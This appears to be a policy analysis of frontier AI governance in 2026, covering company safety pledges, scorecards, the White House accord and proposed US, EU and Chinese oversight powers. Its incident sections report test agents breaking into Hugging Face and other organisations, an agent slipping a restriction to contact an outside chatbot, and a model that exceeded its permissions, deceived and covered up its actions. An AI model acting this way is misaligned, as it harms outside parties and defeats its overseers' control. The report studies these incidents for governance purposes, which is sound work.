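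Carbon pricing is probably the climate policy that transfers worst to AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so governments can tax it or add up each other's cuts. AI has no agreed unit of harm. A tax on computing would charge two developers the same for using 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, even if one's model forecasts storms and the other's helps people make weapons. The amount of computing works better as a reason to look more closely at a model, which is how Belfield would use it. Developers above a threshold would have to submit a risk assessment, and regulators would judge the model by its results in safety tests.

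AI is more like ozone depletion than climate change in the number of companies involved. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on the five to ten largest AI companies, whereas greenhouse gases come from almost every household and factory. But DuPont accepted limits on ozone-depleting CFCs partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. AI developers have no comparable substitute to sell yet, though a rule that only demonstrably safe models may be sold could create a market for one.

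AI also changes much faster. Thirteen years passed between the first scientific warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. If the computing needed for a given AI result keeps falling to a third each year, it would fall to less than one two-hundredth during a five-year delay. But this speed also gives ministers more reason to act, because they may still be in office when a dangerous AI model causes harm, whereas they have little reason to worry about damage fifty years from now.

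Nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to cause a disaster, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, uncertainty about the threshold for disaster made cooperation collapse. An AI agreement would need to give countries reasons to join that do not depend on everyone sharing the same fear.

### Which lessons survive?

The ozone treaty gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. Belfield's chip agreement would do the same by restricting access to chips. This could work while members control the supply, but it will become less effective as other countries learn to make good enough chips.

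An AI agreement could also copy the ozone treaty's method of tightening limits by a vote that binds every member. A fixed computing limit would soon allow much more dangerous models than its drafters intended. A country that expects to lose votes may refuse to join, but if every change needed a new treaty, the limit would probably always be out of date.

Nuclear history suggests that governments should plan for what happens when a member cheats or leaves. Inspectors caught North Korea cheating years before its first bomb test, but other governments failed to stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how to respond to violations or how the United States and China would check on each other.

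Belfield describes chips that would need regular electronic permission to keep working, so suppliers could disable them if a country broke the rules. Nuclear inspectors have no comparable way to disable the plutonium of a country that leaves a treaty. But a buyer would have to trust whoever controlled the permissions not to use them in an unrelated dispute, and a hacker who gained control might be able to shut down hospitals and banks that relied on those chips. A country that feared either would have a strong reason to build its own chips.

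The benefits of AI may be easier to share than those of nuclear technology were. Vermeer suggests that an international body should assure countries that they can benefit from AI without building their own research infrastructure. Under Atoms for Peace, countries received their own reactors, but they can use an AI model over the internet without holding a copy. Sharing access therefore need not spread the ability to remove the model's safeguards. But the provider can cut off that access, so governments will want a firmer guarantee than a company's terms of service.

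Governments can begin work on verification before they have a complete treaty. Countries agreed on the IAEA's standard inspection arrangements under the NPT only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after they founded the agency. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the United States could test verification methods on its own chip exports now, to learn which ones work before an international agreement depends on them. Rival governments may still distrust methods that one country has designed and tested alone, so some trials would need to include those governments.

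## How well have AI companies governed themselves?

No international body inspects AI developers, and they wrote or voluntarily accepted most of the safety rules they have followed so far. Since 2023 they have made several public promises, and researchers have begun to measure how well the companies keep them.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 President Biden announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release and protecting model weights from theft. The companies meant to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the commitments, told Sanger (2026) that the White House knew pledges alone would not be enough, so Biden followed them with an executive order.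 President Trump revoked the order in 2025, which left only the pledges.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish, by February 2025, a safety framework stating what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. But four of the nine companies reviewed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still had no published framework in June 2026. Two of the four, Mistral of France and Z.ai of China, had made the promise in Seoul.

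Under most of the published frameworks, the company tests a model for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add stronger safeguards before continuing. The company also sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results. The institute's reviewers found that few thresholds were numerical, that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisory group, and that xAI's framework did not specify who had the authority to act.

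On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

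Sanger writes that the accord also commits the companies to let outside experts work inside their development teams and raise the alarm if something goes wrong. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) is weaker. In it, the companies promise "independent assessments" of the controls, which an auditor could carry out in occasional visits.

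The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 came out of a meeting that King Charles III held with AI executives in Scotland that September. One of the ten principles is that "technical power confers no right to govern". Another is that only humans should decide to kill or convict people. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Reports differ on whether anyone signed them. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* refers to signatories, whereas Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that companies helped to draft the text but none formally signed it.

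| Promise | What companies promised | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Testing, information sharing, security and public reporting | Nobody in particular | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A published framework, and no model whose risks exceed its limits | Mainly the company | None |
| Companies' own frameworks (from 2023) | Stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous | Mainly the company, with some outside reviews | None under the frameworks; since 2026, California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation |
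| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | The company's auditor and board | None |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Safe and honest AI under human control | Nobody | None |

The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to the business news site PYMNTS. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the signatories agreed with the White House on dates for hiring auditors and convening board committees, but LaCasse found no known penalty for missing those dates.

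### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether only staff who need a company's model weights can access them. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers separately looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

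On average, the companies met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had joined the commitments only about five months before the cut-off. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten averaged 41. The forum may not have caused this gap, because its members include the largest developers, and some of the commitments hardly suit companies that mostly use other firms' models.

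Companies did best where a promise also served their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. The 16 companies averaged just 17 percent on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which is impossible if, as it reports, those 11 scored zero and no company met all three indicators.) The low average may reflect secrecy more than neglect. A thief with the weights would have a copy of the company's main product, so the company has good reason both to guard them and to keep its methods secret.

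The method gives full credit for claims that nobody outside the company has verified, and it misses precautions that a company does not disclose. It also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company that tested its models in 2024 might have done so anyway. Unlike Responsible Care, the commitments left few comparable firms outside to compare with signatories, because most of the leading American AI developers had signed.

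### A scorecard for 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than the promises to the White House. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The evidence included company policies, test results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale where an A equals 4.0.

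| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety | Published a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
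| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Every company did badly on the "existential safety" grade, which covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers also found that almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. Tests on that schedule can protect customers, but they come too late to prevent an accident inside the company.

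The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call, which the institute organised, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

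These objections cast more doubt on how harsh the grades are than on how the companies rank. Wang and colleagues asked different questions and also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top. But both studies rely heavily on what companies disclose, so their rankings may reflect openness as much as safety.

### The promise to pause

In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new framework, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did.

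A reasonable argument for such a change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones carry on and may take the lead, which could make the world less safe. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Between then and the change, its models became more capable, and its business grew so much that a pause would cost far more. By September 2026, Sanger reports, many on Wall Street expected Anthropic's coming share sale to value it at more than $2 trillion.

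A promise that depends on what competitors do is also fragile. If each of four companies may relax its safeguards when another developer operates without them, a fifth company that never had safeguards can release all four from their promises, and the companies with the worst safety practices would set the standard for the rest.

### Test agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

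Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The earliest of these tests was in April, and Anthropic reported a fourth case in September. Meta has also disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its intended environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine. PYMNTS reports that some of the affected organisations never noticed.

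The companies' controls failed in these cases, and some failures went unnoticed for months. Sanger notes that developers discovered virtually all such incidents only afterwards. OpenAI may also have been warned. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. Executives had wanted faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks.

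The number of incidents companies report is a poor basis for ranking them. When victims do not notice a break-in, the public may learn of it only if the developer searches its own records and publishes what it finds. Infosecurity Magazine lists no such disclosures from Google, xAI or Nvidia, the accord's other three signatories. Those companies may have better controls, run fewer risky tests or look less carefully. Anthropic's disclosures are therefore evidence of honesty as well as of weak controls, and a company that expects only embarrassment from looking for problems has a reason to look less.

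### Companies that stopped their own work

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. According to the company's own account in *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

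On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI started its largest run, an agent in one of the company's training runs got past a restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training and testing in which its most capable models used software tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

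OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to a Reuters summary of *The Wall Street Journal*'s report. Sanger adds that it showed high levels of what OpenAI calls deception and covered up its actions. This is the best evidence that self-regulation can work, because the company gave up a product before any customer had used it. It gave up less than it might have, though, since it had begun selling the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, only a few weeks earlier.

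In these cases, the companies accepted delays while racing their competitors. A regulator would have struggled to act as fast, because only the developers knew what their agents were doing. But most of the pauses followed incidents that had already exposed the companies to bad publicity and lawsuits. Like the chemical firms that reduced accidents but not pollution, developers have less reason to act when the danger is mainly to other people and nothing has yet gone wrong.

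Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. Outside evaluators working inside the company could help with that decision. In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators whether or not its competitors did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. Sanger compares the idea to the IAEA's inspectors, but the agency recruits its inspectors from many countries, and they answer to the agency. Evaluators admitted voluntarily may have to leave if the company changes its mind.

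### Could anyone enforce the accord?

Supporters of the accord think it can work without a new law. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, called it far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. He argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break their promises.

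The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it has used this power when companies broke their own privacy policies. It could bring a case on the same grounds against an AI company that falsely claimed an outside auditor had checked its controls. Companies could then develop their own safety methods, and the state would only have to make sure they described those methods truthfully.

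This power is less useful for preventing disasters. Companies that signed the accord promised "robust internal controls", but a company can call almost any controls robust. A first offence may also cost little. The FTC's 2012 settlement with Facebook over broken privacy promises included no fine, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion only in 2019, after the agency accused it of violating that settlement. The law also doesn't stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Severe penalties for broken promises would give companies a reason to promise less.

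Courts can also make companies pay for harm they cause, whether or not they broke a promise. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. Anthropic has warned investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such claims give developers a reason to prevent break-ins, but even these companies could be unable to pay the damages from a catastrophe.

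### Why ask for regulation?

OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September 2026. In his essay three days later, Amodei also asked the industry to coordinate its pace and governments to cooperate worldwide. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

Other executives disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the other companies, argued that each company was responsible for its own safety. Days later, according to Freedom Bunker, he said that if laboratories cannot make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down".

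One explanation for the calls is that none of the companies can safely leave the race on its own, like the two careless firms in the earlier game. They may need the government's help to slow down together, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. This explanation fits the conditions that Anthropic and OpenAI attached to earlier proposals for a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that the proposed pauses would take effect only if several well-funded developers, including some in China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

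Critics suspect that the leading companies want to shut out competitors, as George Stigler's theory of regulation predicts. Compliance costs could help them do so. A mandatory $10 million annual audit would cost a company with $20 billion in sales 0.05 percent of its revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $50 million in sales 20 percent. A rule against releasing model weights would hurt Mistral more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which mainly sell access to models they keep on their own computers. Mistral told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was itself a risk. Mistral also has a commercial interest in the matter, since it competes by giving its models away.

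The calls may also be weak evidence of what companies intend. Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation in September and that Congress was deadlocked, so a company could ask for strict rules without much danger of getting them soon. The institute's reviewers found that the public statements of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' conduct or their positions on legislation. Admitting outside evaluators or cancelling a model is better evidence of a company's intentions, because the company gives something up even if no law follows.

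Companies that call for regulation probably have more than one motive, since a company can fear a disaster and still welcome a rule that hurts its rivals. The details of the laws a company supports are better evidence of its motives than its general appeals. A company that mainly fears the race should accept rules that apply only to the most powerful models, allow inspectors into its own laboratories and leave it liable for harm. One that mainly wants protection from competitors should prefer expensive licences for every developer, restrictions on open models and a safe harbour from lawsuits for developers that already comply.

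## What can governments see and stop in frontier AI?

Governments need powers to enforce rules on AI companies, even rules the companies say they want. The four most important are the powers to demand information from developers, test their models, block a release and punish violations. Each is weak without the others. If officials can fine a company but cannot test its models, they have to rely on the company's own account of what the models do. Officials who can test a model also need the power to block its release, because otherwise they can only ask the company to wait.

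The table shows who held each power over frontier AI in early December 2026. It leaves out general laws on matters such as privacy and fraud, and the Illinois audit law, whose audits begin in 2028.

| Government | Demand information | Test models | Block a model | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide sales |
| China | Yes, for services open to the public | Yes, as part of registration | Yes | Warnings and suspension of the service |
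| United States (federal) | No general power | Only if the company agrees | Through export controls | No penalties specific to AI safety |
| California | Yes | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | From January 2027 | No | No | From January 2027, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| United Kingdom | No | Only if the company agrees | No | No |

### Europe, China and the American states

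The European Union has the broadest written powers. Its AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. A company with $20 billion in sales could be fined $600 million.

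These powers are only four months old, and the Commission rarely punishes companies quickly. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, but the Commission did not issue its first fine under it, €120 million against X, until December 2025. AI developers also have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. Italy's data protection authority acted much faster under an older law. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks.

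China routinely decides which AI services companies may offer to the public. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. But much of the assessment concerns political content, and the rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a strong power to block AI services does not guarantee much protection against catastrophes.

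California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits the ban.

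The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two state laws with a federal draft from June 2026. The state laws generally count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control. A developer whose agents broke into another company's systems without causing such harm might not have to tell the state, even though near-misses of this kind often precede disasters.

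### Testing by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models by the end of 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and has far less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for 2026 to expand it. Neither institute can force a developer to give it access.

The main American developers have voluntarily given CAISI access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

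A voluntary arrangement works well when testers find a flaw that the company also wants to fix. It is less reliable when testers conclude that a profitable model should stay off the market, or when they need weeks of access and a competitor is about to launch.

### Does a release need federal approval?

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department began requiring some AI developers to report safety-test results before releasing a model, under the Defense Production Act of 1950, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The department would not say which companies this covered. The requirement came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

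In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in a draft. Security agencies decide which models qualify using a classified benchmark. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

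Approval has still been partly compulsory in practice. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that in the eight weeks after the order, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before opening it more widely. De Mooy thinks companies go along because resisting would probably be worse for them. A developer can legally release a model without asking, but it has good reason to find out first whether the government objects.

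On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. The force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims and was not "just going to sit around and wait" for them, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

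On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA quotes the White House statement on what the companies agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models, and announce a process for introducing internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
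- Also by 31 January, "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies accepted these deadlines under a voluntary accord. A company could also meet the December deadline without learning much about its models. As Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so each company can still negotiate what its auditor will examine.

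### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would replace this arrangement with legal powers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan revised it in November. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and three House members have circulated a draft SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is the table's main source for MONITOR and SAFE.

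| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan; Obernolte has not joined the revision | Schiff | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who can block | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose approval each release needs | The Commerce Secretary |
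| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The July version of FRONTIER resembles the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed. The government would license private verifiers, and every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

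The Secretary could then stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

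FRONTIER would also have verifiers judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Since nobody knows the probabilities, a verifier whose client wants to release a model can assume high benefits and low risk. However, it would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and it had not warned about the problem.

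The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and lets officials raise this threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations today will take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years. Developers could then train an equally dangerous model without the law applying to them, and lowering the threshold would take another act of Congress.

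Schiff's bill would require companies to get the regulator's approval before putting an advanced model on the market. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argued in October that competition disadvantages companies that put safety first, which makes "voluntary self-regulation difficult to sustain".

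SAFE would give the government more oversight inside the companies. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and before release, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Limits on abilities would be harder to enforce than limits on inputs such as chips, because inspectors can measure abilities only with tests that models may soon outgrow.

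### What happens to the states' laws?

The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports, a provision its drafters aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's revision keeps more protective state laws and overrides weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would prefer one national rule, but a weak one that overrode stricter state laws could leave the public less protected than before.

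Other proposals favor the companies on this point. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. They disagreed over who should run the tests. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating leaked. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

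A new law can weaken a government that already uses broad emergency powers. FRONTIER's emergency orders would be the only way for a federal body to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary shutdowns, but officials could no longer fall back on export controls if that procedure failed.

Any of these bills would be hard to pass. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 senators, so four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would require 11 Republican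 senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, to have a better chance. Congress could also attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that the president needs.

### Eighteen months is a long time

Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model in an emergency almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. One way to see what that delay could mean is to look at the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. If this length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

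2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>.

If the length of the tasks models can do doubles every four months, it grows about 22-fold in 18 months. If a model could do two days of a person's work when the president signed the law, its successor could do about nine weeks of work when the rules began.

| Delay before a rule starts | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
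| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 64 times | 22.6 times | 5.9 times |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. METR, which publishes the best-known measurements, considers them unreliable above 16 hours because its tests contain too few tasks that long. Progress could also slow, and a model that works on its own for 22 times as long is not necessarily 22 times as dangerous. But even at the slowest rate in the table, regulators would be enforcing standards on models much more capable than those Congress had in mind.

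The immediate emergency power covers only part of the gap, because the Secretary has to know about a danger before halting it. For the first 18 months, the Secretary would learn of dangers mostly from the companies, voluntary tests and whatever an agent did in public. FRONTIER is somewhat faster. Its July text would give officials 180 days to write the main rules, and the largest developers one year to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

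Shortening the delay would also give agencies less time to hire staff and hear objections, and a hurried standard might test for the wrong things. Congress could limit these problems by staggering the start dates. Developers already write incident reports and record test results for their own use, so a law could require them to send these to CAISI within weeks and allow more time for federal safety standards.

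### Can officials judge what they find?

More access helps only if somebody knows what to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's June proposal for a federal framework and found that the proposal's most important requirements, including audits and tests for severe risks, depend on methods that do not exist yet. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

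SAFE and FRONTIER take different approaches to this problem. Government evaluators do not depend on the developer for their next contract, so they lack the incentive that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat. But the government would have to recruit them from a small group of people whom AI companies pay far more. Private verifiers can match those salaries by charging developers, but they then depend on developers for income. Under either system, evaluators could approve something they do not fully understand, as the FAA did with MCAS.

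### Models that never reach the public

A rule about releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. The European AI Act has the same limitation, because it mainly covers models that companies put on the market. Developers now use their best models to write code and do research for months before customers see them, so the public and most regulators may know least about the most capable systems.

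SAFE's tests and FRONTIER's emergency orders apply to models that a company uses only internally. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, covers only systems that a company offers to others. It also exempts incidents during structured testing, so either limit could have excluded the attack.

A narrower bill would direct CAISI to monitor how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who asked the government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The monitoring would restrict nobody, but officials would learn from it when stricter rules had become urgent.

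### Developers in other countries

A government can keep a foreign company out of its market, and that threat may influence the company, just as foreign DNA suppliers may agree to screen orders to keep access to American buyers. But the government cannot control what the company does at home. Open-weight models are even harder to control, though they are easy to test. In 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing its permission, and found that agents built on them were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

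Pre-release review is also much less useful if developers' security is weak, because a state that steals a model during development can use it without waiting for approval. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies, and that it therefore has fuller access to their models than the American government does, though this is speculation.

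### Who gets approval, and why?

Broad powers with secret criteria are easy to misuse. When the June order came out, Anthropic was suing the Department of Defense for labelling it a supply-chain risk, a label that barred defence contractors from using its technology. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the new reviews could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Export rules for encryption worked badly, but they stated which key lengths required a licence, so exporters could check their own products. A developer cannot check its model against a classified benchmark.

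De Mooy accepts that the government has good reason to review models with advanced hacking abilities and to keep some of its tests classified. She wants it to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, the time limits for reviews, and their outcomes. Developers could then plan for reviews, and outsiders could notice if the government treated one company worse than another. Publishing the thresholds might help a company design a model to stay just below them, but the classified tests could catch some of these models.

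### Enforcing the limits on chips

Chip controls are the United States' strongest tool for influencing AI development abroad, and the government has weakened them. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report, based on licensing records, that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now classes Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had delivered none of these chips by May, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China.

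If all the chips had arrived, they would have filled 88 data centres of 10,000 chips each. Smugglers would struggle to move that many, so deciding whom to license may matter more than searching for smugglers.

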